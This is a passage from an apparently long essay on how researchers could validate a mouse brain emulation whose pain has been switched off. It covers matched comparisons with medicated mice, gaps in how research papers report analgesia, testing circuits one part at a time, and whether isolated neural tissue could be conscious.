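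If an emulation's cingulate works like a mouse's, silencing the corresponding neurons might relieve its pain without a complete simulation of morphine. But the modeller would have to identify those neurons. The gene therapy targets them using the genetic machinery that switches on the mu-opioid receptor, and a model made only from wiring lacks that machinery. The modeller would also have to guess how much to reduce each neuron's firing.

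Even the direction of the change may be wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that an excitatory neuron's rate is 30 spikes a second minus the rate of a neuron that inhibits it. If the inhibitory neuron fires 20 times a second, the excitatory neuron fires 10 times. A drug that acts only on the inhibitory neuron and halves its rate would raise the excitatory neuron's rate to 20, but a modeller who halved both rates would lower it to 5. The reversal is biologically plausible, since *Role of the Prefrontal Cortex in Pain Processing* suggests that opioids may relieve pain partly by quietening inhibitory neurons, which lets other neurons fire.

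The right adjustment also depends on the animal's history. Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025), in *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, found that fentanyl suppressed cingulate activity in mice that had never had an opioid, but not in tolerant mice when they were in the place where they had learned to expect the drug. A fixed reduction would be wrong for one of these groups. Chronic pain may matter too. WashU's *Scientists identify brain's brake that shuts off chronic pain* (2026) reports evidence that chronic pain makes mu-opioid receptors less able to restrain the locus coeruleus, a brainstem region. A simulated dose that worked on an emulation of a healthy mouse might therefore do too little for an emulation of a mouse with chronic pain.

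### Telling whether the pain has gone

Suppose researchers give an emulated mouse simulated morphine and then inject an irritant into its simulated paw. A living mouse without a painkiller would lick the paw, but the emulation does not. The drug may have prevented pain, or it may only have disabled the neurons that control licking, or the scan may have missed the connections that make a mouse in pain lick. In the last two cases, the emulation could be in pain without showing it.

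A lack of pain behaviour after a painkiller is good evidence of relief only if the emulation would have shown that behaviour when in pain. Researchers could test this by hurting it without the drug, but the drug was meant to make this unnecessary. Checking the painkiller therefore requires a faithful emulation, but researchers need a working painkiller to test the emulation's fidelity humanely.

Some invented probabilities show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that before the test the drug has a 50% chance of working, and that if it works the emulation will refrain from licking 95% of the time. If the emulation is known to behave like a mouse that licks 95% of the time when in pain, seeing no licking raises the chance that the drug worked to 95%. If the emulation is so uncertain a copy that it might fail to lick half the time even when in pain, the chance rises only to

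$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.50} \approx 66\%.$$

This is still evidence, but it leaves a one in three chance that the emulation is suffering.

Researchers could check the block before risking any pain, because they can read every neuron in an emulation and see whether the target cells have gone quiet. They may not need a painful stimulus. In the mice that Corder and colleagues studied, a light touch activated 18% of the nociceptive ensemble and a somewhat firmer one activated 31%. If these touches normally activate an emulation's ensemble and stop doing so after the modification, the block works at least for weak signals. A block that sets the cells' output to zero will then work for strong signals too, but a simulated drug might not, as the 12-millivolt example shows.

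This check can work even if the emulation doesn't behave like a mouse, but the silenced cells must play the same part in the emulation as in living mice, and damage signals must have no other way to cause pain. Researchers can test the second condition most easily after cutting nociceptive input, because they can search the model's wiring for any remaining route from the pain receptors to the brain. If they silence the receptors themselves, no damage signal reaches the brain, however badly the scan copied it. Modifications that preserve more of the animal's behaviour, such as silencing the amygdala ensemble, depend on more assumptions about how the copied brain produces pain.

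A modification's side effects could provide another check. Silencing CGRP neurons makes living mice less wary of unfamiliar food, so researchers could offer the emulated mouse a new food before and after silencing them. If its wariness fell by about as much as it does in living mice, the researchers would have evidence, without causing pain, that they had silenced the right cells and that those cells have some of their normal effects. But the emulated mouse could still be in pain if damage signals reached the rest of its brain by another route.

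## Comparing a pain-free emulation with a pain-free animal

A pain-free emulation differs from a normal mouse both because it is a copy and because it feels no pain. Researchers can remove the difference in pain with a matched comparison, in which the mouse undergoes the same modification as the emulation. If the emulation gets simulated morphine, the mouse gets real morphine. If a programmer silences part of the emulation's amygdala, researchers silence the same cells in the mouse, much as Shiu and colleagues silenced the same neurons in their fly model and in living flies. Matched comparison is the main reply to the argument that nobody can validate a pain-free emulation.

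### Dividing the gap

Let $y$ be a test result, with the subscript $O$ for the original and $E$ for the emulation. Write $0$ in brackets if pain is on and $m$ if the modification has turned it off. The gap between the modified emulation and a normal mouse is then

$$y_E(m) - y_O(0) = \underbrace{[y_E(m) - y_O(m)]}_{\text{matched gap}} + \underbrace{[y_O(m) - y_O(0)]}_{\text{effect on the mouse}}.$$

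The equation holds for any numbers, because the two $y_O(m)$ terms cancel. It is useful because researchers can measure everything in it without letting the emulation feel pain. The matched gap is the difference between the emulation and a mouse in the same condition. The effect on the mouse is what the modification does to a living animal, and measuring it doesn't involve the emulation.

In the earlier example, a mouse turned back on 40% of its attempts to cross a painful floor and its pain-free emulation on 10%. Suppose the mouse turns back on 12% when it is on a painkiller. (This number is invented too.) Then

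$$-30 = -2 - 28.$$

Relieving a real mouse's pain lowers its score by 28 points, so the pain-free emulation differs from a pain-free mouse by only 2 points.

A matched comparison can also expose an error that happens to cancel the effect of removing pain. The overly timid emulation, which turned back on 40% of trials, looked like a perfect copy of the normal mouse, but its rate is 28 points higher than the medicated mouse's 12%.

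Small gaps are hard to measure. If the 10% and the 12% each came from 100 independent crossings, the 95% confidence interval for the matched gap would run from about −11 to +7 points. The painful floor is also a poor test of whether an emulation matches a mouse on painkillers, because the mouse hardly ever turns back and any emulation that keeps walking forward will come close to matching it. Researchers would learn more from a test in which medicated mice still make varied choices, such as a maze with several wrong turns.

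### What a match leaves unknown

The matched gap of −2 points is about a mouse on painkillers. To predict what the emulation would do with its pain restored, researchers also need to know whether pain contributes as much in the emulation as in the mouse. Let $P_O = y_O(0) - y_O(m)$ be the amount pain adds to the mouse's score, which is 28 points here, and let $P_E = y_E(0) - y_E(m)$ be the amount it would add to the emulation's. The emulation's error with pain on is then

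$$y_E(0) - y_O(0) = [y_E(m) - y_O(m)] + (P_E - P_O).$$

The emulations in this table all have the same matched gap of −2 points.

| Pain's contribution in the emulation ($P_E$) | Emulation's rate with pain on | Error with pain on (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | −30 |
| 28 | 38% | −2 |
| 50 | 60% | +20 |

An emulation whose scan missed the pain fibres from the feet would be in the top row. It does well in the matched comparison because the painkiller puts the mouse in roughly the emulation's permanent condition. Finding out which row applies would require measuring $y_E(0)$, which means having the emulation cross the floor with its pain switched on.

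So a matched comparison answers premise 4 of the argument, about telling the modification apart from copying errors, but does little to answer premise 5, about extrapolating to an emulation that can feel pain. A laboratory studying how mice on painkillers explore a maze doesn't need $P_E$, but for a laboratory testing new painkillers, $P_E$ is what it needs most.

### Painkillers, pain and spoiled data

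People who experiment on animals have argued for decades about the effect on the mouse, $y_O(m) - y_O(0)$. In interviews with Canadian researchers for *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science*, over half of the scientists worried that painkillers might interfere with their experiments, while none of the veterinarians did. One pain scientist, who already had many variables to control, asked, "now you want me to add a variable?" Another, who studied hormones and the brain, withheld the painkiller until at least halfway through surgery for fear of bleeding, knowing that the animal would wake up with a headache. According to *Ethical and IACUC Considerations Regarding Analgesia and Pain Management in Laboratory Rodents* (Carbone, 2019), such worries lead scientists to ask their ethics committees for permission to leave pain untreated.

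The worries have some basis. Buprenorphine, an opioid that laboratories often give to rodents, makes mice more active and rats drowsy. Morphine has made tumours grow in some mouse experiments and suppressed them in others. A scientist who studies daily rhythms or cancer therefore has good reason to care which drug an animal received.

But untreated pain changes an animal too. It raises stress hormones, alters the heart rate and weakens parts of the immune system. Rodents in pain also eat and sleep less and build poorer nests. Peterson, Nunamaker and Turner (2017), in *To Treat or Not to Treat*, point out that committees often neglect these effects when considering whether to let a scientist withhold painkillers. The National Academies' *Effective Pain Management* holds that most experiments can prevent or reduce pain without losing validity, unless they are studies of pain.

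Anyone choosing a standard for an emulation has the same problem. Suppose researchers implant electrodes in a mouse's brain and record from it the next day without giving it a painkiller. The recording shows the activity of a mouse that has just had a hole drilled in its skull, though the researchers may think of that activity as normal. A perfect copy of the healthy animal would not match the recording.

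Readers often cannot tell from a published paper which condition an animal was in. Carbone and Austin (2016), in *Pain and Laboratory Animals*, scored 400 papers whose methods included major surgery that the animals were meant to survive, and checked earlier papers when the methods section referred to them. An anaesthetic or a painkiller was mentioned in 338 papers, but only 98 of those (29%) mentioned painkillers after the operation. None of the 302 papers that didn't mention postoperative painkillers stated that the scientists had withheld them, and none discussed how pain or its treatment might have affected the results.

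Some of those animals probably did get painkillers. Carbone and Austin chose operations that nobody could perform on a conscious animal, and 64 papers still didn't mention an anaesthetic. Authors who leave out an anaesthetic they must have used may well leave out a painkiller too, since they could have operated without one. A modeller who downloads the data therefore can't tell whether a recording is closer to $y_O(0)$ or to $y_O(m)$.

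The problem is especially serious for brain recordings, since many of them require opening the skull. King, Reiber and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia and analgesia for experimental craniotomy in mice and rats*, found that only 12% of studies from 2009 (111 of 911) and 25% of studies from 2019 (335 of 1,333) reported a painkiller or local anaesthetic around the time of this operation. *Reporting animal research*, which explains a widely used set of publication guidelines called ARRIVE, now asks authors to give the drug, dose and timing, and to explain any decision to withhold painkillers that a reader would expect. Recordings from studies that follow this advice would be far more useful for validating an emulation.

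Researchers can test whether pain relief spoils a particular measurement, and occasionally they do. In *Perioperative pregabalin does not alter behavioural or diffuse noxious inhibitory control responses*, Di Domenico, Kucharczyk and colleagues (2026) studied two operations that give rats lasting pain: tying off spinal nerves and putting cancer cells into a leg bone. At the end of surgery, each rat received one injection of either the painkiller pregabalin or salt water. Two weeks later, the injured rats were more sensitive to a poke in the paw and put less weight on the affected leg, with no detectable difference between the two injections. The drug had helped slightly in the first few days after the nerve operation.

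This result undermines one common excuse for withholding painkillers. Only 27 of 502 earlier papers on the nerve operation, and 16 of 126 on the bone cancer, reported giving any around the time of surgery. But each group had only about ten rats, so Di Domenico and colleagues could have missed a small effect. They also tested the rats long after a single dose would have worn off. A matched comparison on a painful floor requires knowing how an animal behaves while the drug is working, when the effect may be large.

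### Making the modification the same

A comparison is matched only if the mouse and the emulation have undergone the same modification, which is difficult with drugs, partly because painkillers reduce pain without eliminating it. *Analgesic drug efficacy in mouse postoperative pain* (Schran, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) pooled 43 studies of mice after surgery and found that painkillers reduced measures of pain by 0.46 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated mouse is better off than about 68% of untreated mice, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. The National Academies consider it usually impossible to eliminate pain in an awake animal, and also undesirable, because some pain keeps an injured animal from hurting itself further.

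A programmer, by contrast, can set the output of every pain receptor to zero. If the emulation feels no pain and the mouse still feels some, the matched gap is misleading. Suppose the painkiller removed only 80% of pain's effect on the mouse that scored 12%. Removing all of it would have lowered the score by 35 points instead of 28, to 5%. The emulation's 10% would then be 5 points too high, although it looked 2 points too low compared with the medicated mouse.

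Researchers could correct this by weakening the simulated drug until it relieved pain only as well as the real one does. The comparison would then be fair, but the emulation might be in pain, which the modification was meant to prevent. They could instead use a stronger modification on the mouse, such as a local anaesthetic that numbs its feet completely. On the painful floor, this would probably match silenced receptors better than morphine would, but the mouse also couldn't feel the floor's texture, so the programmer would have to silence the emulation's touch receptors too.

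Side effects cause a similar problem. Sandberg hopes for highly selective virtual painkillers, which would be good for the emulation's welfare but would undermine a matched comparison. If buprenorphine makes the living mouse restless and the simulated drug doesn't make the emulation restless, the difference will look like an error in the scan.

King and colleagues recommend adding control groups to find out what a drug does apart from relieving pain. For example, the mouse could cross a harmless floor as well as the painful one, each with and without the drug. These numbers are again invented.

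| Floor | Mouse without the drug | Mouse with the drug | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Painful | 40% | 12% | −28 |
| Harmless | 8% | 5% | −3 |

The drug makes the mouse turn back slightly less often even when nothing hurts. If its side effects are the same on both floors, they account for 3 of the 28 points, and pain relief accounts for the other 25. An emulation whose modification blocks only pain should therefore turn back on about 15% of crossings of the painful floor. The emulation that turned back on 10% would then be 5 points too low instead of 2.

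This correction assumes that the effects of the drug and of the pain add together. They may not, since a drug that makes mice restless might affect a mouse in pain differently from a comfortable one. Matching the side effects would avoid the assumption, but the modeller would have to know where the drug acts throughout the brain.

Modifications that don't use drugs are easier to match. A mild cage is the same for both animals. Silencing a known group of neurons is harder to match, but researchers can silence them in living mice and then find the corresponding cells in the scan.

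How the mouse receives the drug also matters. An injection requires someone to pick the animal up and hold it still, which is stressful and may hurt, while a simulated drug requires no handling. Some laboratories avoid the stress by mixing painkillers into jelly or Nutella, but then they can't be sure how much each mouse has eaten. A careful team might simulate the handling too, or give the untreated mice a dummy injection so that at least the living animals have the same experience.

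### Breeding animals that suffer less

Gene editing might provide a better match. In *No Pain, No Gain?*, Devolder and Eggel (2019) propose creating research animals with less capacity to suffer from pain, building on the philosopher Adam Shriver's proposal to do this to farm animals. The edits would weaken the affective side of pain and leave the sensory side alone, so that an animal still notices and reacts to a harmful stimulus but doesn't mind it. Experiments on mice have linked the affective side to particular molecules, including the enzymes AC1 and AC8.

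Devolder and Eggel assume that animal experiments will continue for the foreseeable future, and ask how to make them less bad. European law requires scientists to minimise suffering and to show that the expected benefits of an experiment justify the harm to the animals. Those benefits are hard to predict. If the animals suffered less, the uncertain benefits would have less harm to outweigh.

Devolder and Eggel think the strongest objection to their proposal is the loss of scientific validity. They concede that nobody yet knows how removing pain would affect results, and they want more research. But they think scientists apply the objection selectively, since laboratories already accept variation from staff turnover, housing and differences in equipment. Pain itself also disturbs experiments, and an edited gene might do so less than repeated doses of morphine. They conclude that pain-free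 animals would be suitable for most research but not all, to be decided case by case. They also ask whether society should accept somewhat worse data if it means much less suffering.

In comments published with the paper, one reviewer wanted a proper discussion of what suffering is and whether animals have intrinsic value. Devolder and Eggel replied that anyone who accepts animal experiments already accepts using animals as means, so making them suffer less shows them no further disrespect. Another reviewer doubted that anyone could separate the unpleasantness of pain from other systems in the body. This doubt is serious because some neurons influence both pain and appetite, as the last section described.

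The same reviewer also thought that scientists who withhold painkillers to protect validity usually do so because they fear the drug's effects on inflammation or healing, not because they think the experiment needs the pain. Devolder and Eggel replied that an experiment with pain relief yields "Knowledge x" and one without it yields "Knowledge y", and that results are valid only for the conditions in which scientists obtained them. These are in effect $y_O(m)$ and $y_O(0)$. They also called the result without pain relief more valid on the face of it, because the drug might have had unknown effects. That concedes too much, since by their own argument untreated pain has unknown effects as well, and neither result is more valid until somebody states what it is for.

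A mouse that had never minded pain would be unusually useful for emulation because researchers could scan it, and an accurate copy would lack whatever the mouse lacks. They would not have to simulate a drug, and they could use the mouse's ordinary behaviour as the standard for the emulation's.

Emulating a mouse that lacks AC1 raises two problems. First, a wiring diagram doesn't show which enzymes a neuron contains, so this mouse's connectome might look much like any other mouse's. If the modeller filled in the missing details with values from normal mice, the emulation could have a capacity for suffering that the original mouse never had. Second, the emulation would be a copy of an abnormal mouse, so researchers could learn from it about normal mice only as far as the two kinds of mouse are alike.

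A pain-free emulation and a pain-free animal may not be very alike, because an animal that has never minded pain grows up differently from one that stops minding it as an adult. It learns different lessons about hot surfaces and other mice. If a programmer switches off pain at the start of an emulation of a normal mouse, the emulation still remembers being hurt. The right comparison is therefore an adult mouse that gets its first painkiller on the day the emulation starts to run, rather than a mouse altered for life. If the emulation runs for a month, the mouse needs a month of treatment. It may become tolerant to the drug in that time, but the emulation will not unless somebody has simulated tolerance.

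### Replacement, reduction and refinement

In a later paper, *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement*, Camenzind and Eggel (2022) conclude that such animals mostly fit the three Rs as the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch originally set them out in 1959. Replacement can be absolute, which means using no animals, or relative, which means using animals that are less able to suffer. Edited mice would meet only the relative form. They would also count as refinement, since they would suffer less in the same experiment. Reduction originally meant using the right number of animals for a given experiment, and editing their genes doesn't affect that number.

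The conclusion depends on the editing working as planned. People who cannot feel pain have more injuries and die earlier on average, and edited mice might get hurt more often too. Changing how mice feel pain might also change how they treat each other, which nobody has properly studied. Devolder and Eggel expected the animals to keep guarding their injuries, because some studies found that reactions to sudden harm remain when pain is no longer unpleasant. One of their reviewers was more worried and pointed out that even a painless wound can become infected and kill.

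Camenzind and Eggel also argue that the three Rs leave out some kinds of harm, because Russell and Burch counted only bad experiences. On that view, there is nothing wrong with painlessly killing the many surplus animals that laboratories would breed while developing an edited strain. Swiss law also counts major interference with an animal's abilities as harm, even if the animal never notices. Someone who accepts the Swiss definition might object to removing an emulated mouse's pain even if the procedure worked perfectly.

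Validating an emulation by matched comparison uses living animals, even though computer models are a standard example of absolute replacement under the three Rs. Researchers need mice with and without the painkiller, on both painful and harmless floors, and every new test requires more mice. The medicated mice at least suffer less than the untreated ones.

A committee might still refuse to approve an experiment that hurts living mice so that a future emulation need not suffer, particularly if its members doubt that software can suffer at all. Camenzind and Eggel describe a Swiss project that planned to study the harms of a procedure so that later experiments could be gentler. The authorities denied it a licence because they considered studies done solely to improve future experiments unwarranted.

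### Recording the original before the scan

Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who want to compare an emulation with the animal it was copied from must record that animal under pain relief before the scan. They therefore have to choose the modification and the tests in advance. If they choose morphine and later find that the model has no usable opioid receptors, the morphine recordings will be of little use, and they cannot make new ones.

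The first recording session can also affect the second. Suppose the mouse crosses the painful floor without a painkiller on Monday and with one on Thursday. By Thursday it has learned that the floor hurts, so it may turn back even if it feels no pain. Reversing the order avoids this problem, but Monday's drug may still be affecting the mouse on Thursday, or the mouse may have learned that the floor is safe. With a large group of mice, researchers can average out the effect of the order by giving half of them the drug in the first session and the rest in the second, but they can't do this with one mouse.

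The emulation starts from the brain as it was at the scan, including its memories of all this testing. If researchers scan the mouse on Friday and put its emulation on the floor, the emulation will be facing the test for the third time, so they should compare it with a mouse that is also on its third test. One solution is to train the original until its score stops changing, and to make the last recording, under the painkiller, just before the scan. But the brain might then still contain morphine when it is scanned, and the modeller would have to decide whether the emulation should start with the drug in its system.

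Human volunteers would make some of this easier. A person can report how much a painkiller helps and can agree to a long programme of tests. The pianist in the earlier example could play the same piece with and without a painkiller for her sore fingers, and her emulation could later play it with its pain switched off. But her performances would still differ from day to day, and she would have to spend some of the last weeks of her life being tested.

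### One mouse or the average mouse

If recordings from the original mouse are missing, researchers can use recordings from other mice. Animal researchers normally treat a laboratory mouse as representative of mice in general. This may be good enough for an emulation of a typical mouse, but it leaves much uncertain about whether an emulation of a particular mouse, or of a person, matches that individual.

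An average effect of −28 points could mean that every mouse turns back 28 points less often on the painkiller, or that half turn back 10 points less often and half 46. The National Academies note that strains of mice and rats respond differently to painkillers, and Carbone adds that nobody knows the effective doses for every sex, age and genetic type. The pregabalin experiment used only male rats. If researchers have no record of how the original animal responded to the painkiller, they must guess how much its behavior would have changed.

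Suppose medicated mice from the same litter turn back on anywhere from 2% to 25% of crossings. An emulation that turns back on 10% is well inside that range, but so is most of the litter. The result shows that the emulation behaves like some mouse on painkillers, but gives hardly any reason to think it behaves like the mouse that was scanned, because an emulation of a littermate would probably have passed too.

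## Testing the emulation in parts

A matched comparison cannot show how much pain would change the emulation's behaviour, because the emulation never feels any. Researchers might learn more from part-by-part testing, in which they validate separate circuits or regions before running the whole emulation, or instead of running it. For example, they could send every signal that a burn produces to a simulated spinal cord with no brain attached, and most people would not expect it to suffer. Researchers can check much of the copied pain system this way, but not how that system affects the rest of the brain.

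### Recording and replaying a circuit's input

Suppose researchers want to test the emulated mouse's copy of the spinal circuit that handles signals from one hind paw. They decide which neurons belong to the circuit and list every connection that enters or leaves it. In the living mouse, they pinch the paw and record the signals on those connections. After the scan, they separate the copied circuit from the rest of the emulation and make its input fibres fire at exactly the recorded times. If $x$ is the recorded input, $y$ the recorded output and $F$ the simulated circuit, the error at time $t$ is

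$$e_t = F(x)_t - y_t.$$

The input comes from the living mouse, so mistakes elsewhere in the emulation cannot affect the result. If an output neuron fired 40 times in the second after the pinch and its copy fires 3 times (invented numbers), the fault lies in the copied circuit or in the recording. Jebeile and Barberousse complained that modellers usually can't isolate a faulty part, but this test at least lets modellers narrow the search.

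However, the recording has to be nearly complete. If the electrodes miss a third of the incoming fibres, even a perfect copy will give the wrong output. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, but by 2025 no method had captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings of chemical signals are even sparser. Somebody also has to pinch the mouse while recording from it. An anaesthetic would spare it the pain but would probably change the circuit's response.

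### The fly's visual system

Vision avoids much of the recording problem because the input is light, so modellers can show a simulated eye the same flashes and moving edges that other laboratories showed to living flies. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share properties, which left 734 numbers to estimate: two electrical properties for each type and a synaptic strength for each kind of connection between types. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

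The researchers set the 734 numbers by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neurons. They trained 50 models this way and compared the models' responses with published experiments.

Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Earlier experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that detected motion best was right for 30. These results are less impressive because models with random electrical properties and synaptic strengths also predicted the preferences accurately. The wiring seems to be mostly enough to predict them, provided the modeller knows which synapses excite and which inhibit.

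Predicting how neurons respond to motion is a harder test, and the random models did poorly on it. The trained models correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. They also made mistakes, such as predicting that a bright flash would raise the voltage of Tm4 cells, which it does not do in living flies.

The 50 models did not all work in the same way. T4c, a subtype of T4 cell, prefers upward motion in living flies. It also did so in one group of models, whose average error on the motion task was 5.297. In a second group, T4c preferred downward motion, and two types of input cell also had their preferences reversed. That group's average error was 5.316, less than 0.4% higher, so it would be hard to tell the two groups apart by their performance on the task, but a recording from T4c alone would be enough.

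A copied pain circuit could have the same kind of fault. It might pull the paw away at the right moment even though some of its neurons respond in the opposite way from the mouse's. Replaying the input would reveal this only if researchers compared some of the circuit's neurons, as well as its output, with the mouse's.

Pain circuits will probably be harder to model, because their task is less clear and they depend more on neuromodulation, which the fly model leaves out. The fly's visual neurons are also sparsely connected, which makes their activity easier to predict. In simulated networks, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from its connections and the network's task. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 in networks with a tenth of the possible connections, but 0.38 in networks with four-fifths of them. When they also had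 estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in both cases.

### Where to cut

Part-by-part testing works best if the brain divides into parts that have little effect on one another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some reason to hope that it does. In its model of the fly brain, activity is best described in terms of small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. But studies of the wiring alone find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely. Only experiments that stimulate neurons in living flies can show how far the signals travel.

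A mouse's pain system may not divide neatly into parts, even if most of its brain does. For example, a boundary drawn around the CGRP neurons would also cut through the circuits that control appetite.

### Pain circuits without a brain, and a brain without pain signals

The spinal cord is the easiest place to start. Its pain circuits receive fibres from the skin and send signals to the muscles, the brainstem and the thalamus. The emulation whose scan missed the pain fibres from the feet did well in the matched comparison, but a replay test would expose the gap. Without those fibres, the recorded signals could not enter the spinal cord, and the neurons that project to the brain would not fire. Researchers could then replay the spinal cord's recorded output to a copy of the parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay, and check whether its CGRP neurons fire as they do in a living mouse.

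Researchers could test the rest of the emulated brain by giving it recordings from the mouse's eyes, ears and touch receptors, but not from its pain fibres. The recordings should come from a time when the mouse was comfortable, so that the missing pain signals would have made little difference.

Biologists have already built a living pain pathway without most of the brain. Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, grew four clusters of human cells, called organoids, from stem cells. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*, explains that the clusters represent the sensory neurons outside the spinal cord, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. The researchers placed the clusters in a row, and over about 100 days they fused into a centimetre-long "assembloid" of nearly 4 million cells. Capsaicin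 applied to the sensory end set off waves of activity through the assembloid.

The researchers then disabled Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mostly on sensory neurons. Some people with mutations in this channel cannot feel pain. The sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the synchronized waves through the four clusters disappeared. A test that checked only whether the sensory cluster fired would not have detected the fault.

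Researchers could also simulate the pathway in an assembloid and compare the simulation with the original. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models of pain, lists several chemicals that researchers have applied to an assembloid of this kind, including glutamate and drugs that block glutamate receptors. A good simulation should respond to these chemicals as the assembloid does. But the assembloid's cells resemble those of an early fetus, so a match would give little reason to trust a copy of an adult's pain pathway.

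### Why parts that pass can fail together

Small errors can add up along a chain. Suppose each of the four relays from skin to cortex passes its own replay test with a signal 10% too strong, which is within the tolerance. In its own test, each relay receives the correct recorded input. Once they are connected, each receives the exaggerated output of the one before, and the signal that reaches the cortex is too strong by a factor of

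$$1.1^4 \approx 1.46.$$

If some relays were too strong and others too weak, the errors would partly cancel.

Loops can make matters much worse. Replayed input is fixed, so it does not change when the circuit's output does. In a living brain, a circuit's output often returns to it through other regions. Suppose circuit A multiplies its input by $a$, and circuit B multiplies A's output by $b$ and adds the result to A's input. If the outside signal is steady at 1, A's output $y$ settles where

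$$y = a(1 + by), \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{a}{1 - ab}.$$

If B inhibits A instead, the minus sign in the last fraction becomes a plus. The strengths below are invented.

| | Strength of each circuit | Output if B excites A | Output if B inhibits A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Living brain | 0.90 | 4.74 | 0.497 |
| Emulation | 0.95 | 9.74 | 0.499 |

Each copied circuit is less than 6% too strong when tested separately, but when the two are connected in a loop where each excites the other, they produce twice the correct output. If both circuits had a strength of 1, the activity in the loop would grow without limit.

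An inhibiting loop, by contrast, almost hides the error. The brain has such pathways running to the spinal cord, where they can dampen pain signals. An emulation with these pathways might therefore seem more accurate than its separate circuits are. The errors would show if something such as a drug or an injury weakened the inhibition.

Circuits also behave differently depending on the chemicals around them. A frightened mouse and a calm one may have different amounts of noradrenaline and natural opioids in the spinal cord, and recordings of spikes do not measure either. If researchers adjust a copied circuit to match recordings from a frightened mouse, they may build the effect of those chemicals into its synaptic strengths. The circuit will pass a test that replays the same recordings, but when researchers connect it to an emulated brain that releases its own simulated opioids, the opioids'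 effect will be applied twice.

### The links that remain untested

Suppose the emulated mouse's spinal pain circuits pass their replay tests and the rest of its brain matches a comfortable mouse's. On the painful floor from the earlier example, the emulation might still turn back on 60% of trials instead of 40%, because the connections from its amygdala to the circuits that make it turn back are too strong. The spinal tests did not include those connections. The tests of the rest of the brain did, but without pain signals the connections had little activity to transmit.

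People who doubt that a pain-free emulation can be validated mostly worry about errors like this one. They want to know whether an accurate pain signal would change the emulation's choices, memory and appetite as it changes a mouse's, and testing the two sides of the boundary separately does not show this.

Researchers could narrow the gap with overlapping tests. They might test the spinal cord with the parabrachial nucleus, then the parabrachial nucleus with the amygdala, then the amygdala with the circuits that control movement. These tests would cover every direct link in the chain, but not loops that run through all four regions. An error in the amygdala's connections would show up in the last test if researchers replayed the activity that pain causes in the amygdala.

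That test is also much more likely to cause suffering than a test of the spinal cord. Researchers could reduce the risk by using smaller parts, but they would then have more links to check. Four parts can have up to 6 pairwise links, and ten can have up to 45. The size at which a part might begin to suffer therefore greatly affects how many links researchers would have to check.

### Whether an isolated part could suffer

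Sergiu Pasca, who led the work on the assembloid, says it doesn't feel pain. He told Goldman that other brain centres must process its signals before anyone experiences something unpleasant, and that the assembloid lacks those centres. In a radio report by Hamilton (2025), he also said the pathway doesn't feel pain, and Hamilton explained that it has no link to the areas behind an emotional response. Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London who was not involved, agrees that assembloids "cannot model the pain experience". She told Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, that she would like to see a model that also includes the pathways from the brain back to the spinal cord.

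Pasca's argument is reasonable for the circuit he built, which seems to cover mainly the sensory side of pain. It applies equally well to an emulated spinal cord. But it is weaker for a simulated parabrachial nucleus or amygdala, which his assembloid leaves out. If researchers test only parts that lack the unpleasant side of pain, they also learn nothing about whether the emulation has copied that side correctly.

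Larger pieces of brain raise the more general question of whether brain tissue could be conscious with no sensory input and no way to act. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) calls such cases "islands of awareness" and discusses three candidates: brains kept active outside the skull, organoids, and cortex that surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy. People can be conscious while almost cut off from the world. Some patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, become so paralysed that they seem brain-dead, and a few later recall having been vividly conscious. A simulated circuit receiving recorded input isn't strictly an island, because the recordings carry information from the world, but it might be equally unable to show that it was in distress.

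The best evidence comes from the epilepsy operation, called a hemispherotomy. Surgeons cut the connections of a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared recordings from the scalps of ten awake children before and after such operations. Bayne, Seth and Massimini were among the researchers. They measured how the power $P$ of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency $f$ rises, which roughly follows

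$$P \propto f^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is negative and becomes more negative when slow waves dominate, as in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery, $\beta$ fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children, to values typical of deep sleep in healthy children. Activity in the other hemisphere still resembled wakefulness. Slow waves were still present in recordings made up to about three years after the operation.

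Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, but they are cautious because slow waves do not rule out experience. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience only about 70% of the time, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite strong slow waves. The isolated tissue was also diseased, and its activity was already somewhat slow before surgery.

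Results from brain scans are more mixed. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that activity in two children's isolated hemispheres resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, analysed eight isolated hemispheres with enough undamaged tissue and found activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active during daydreaming and remembering. They consider this activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

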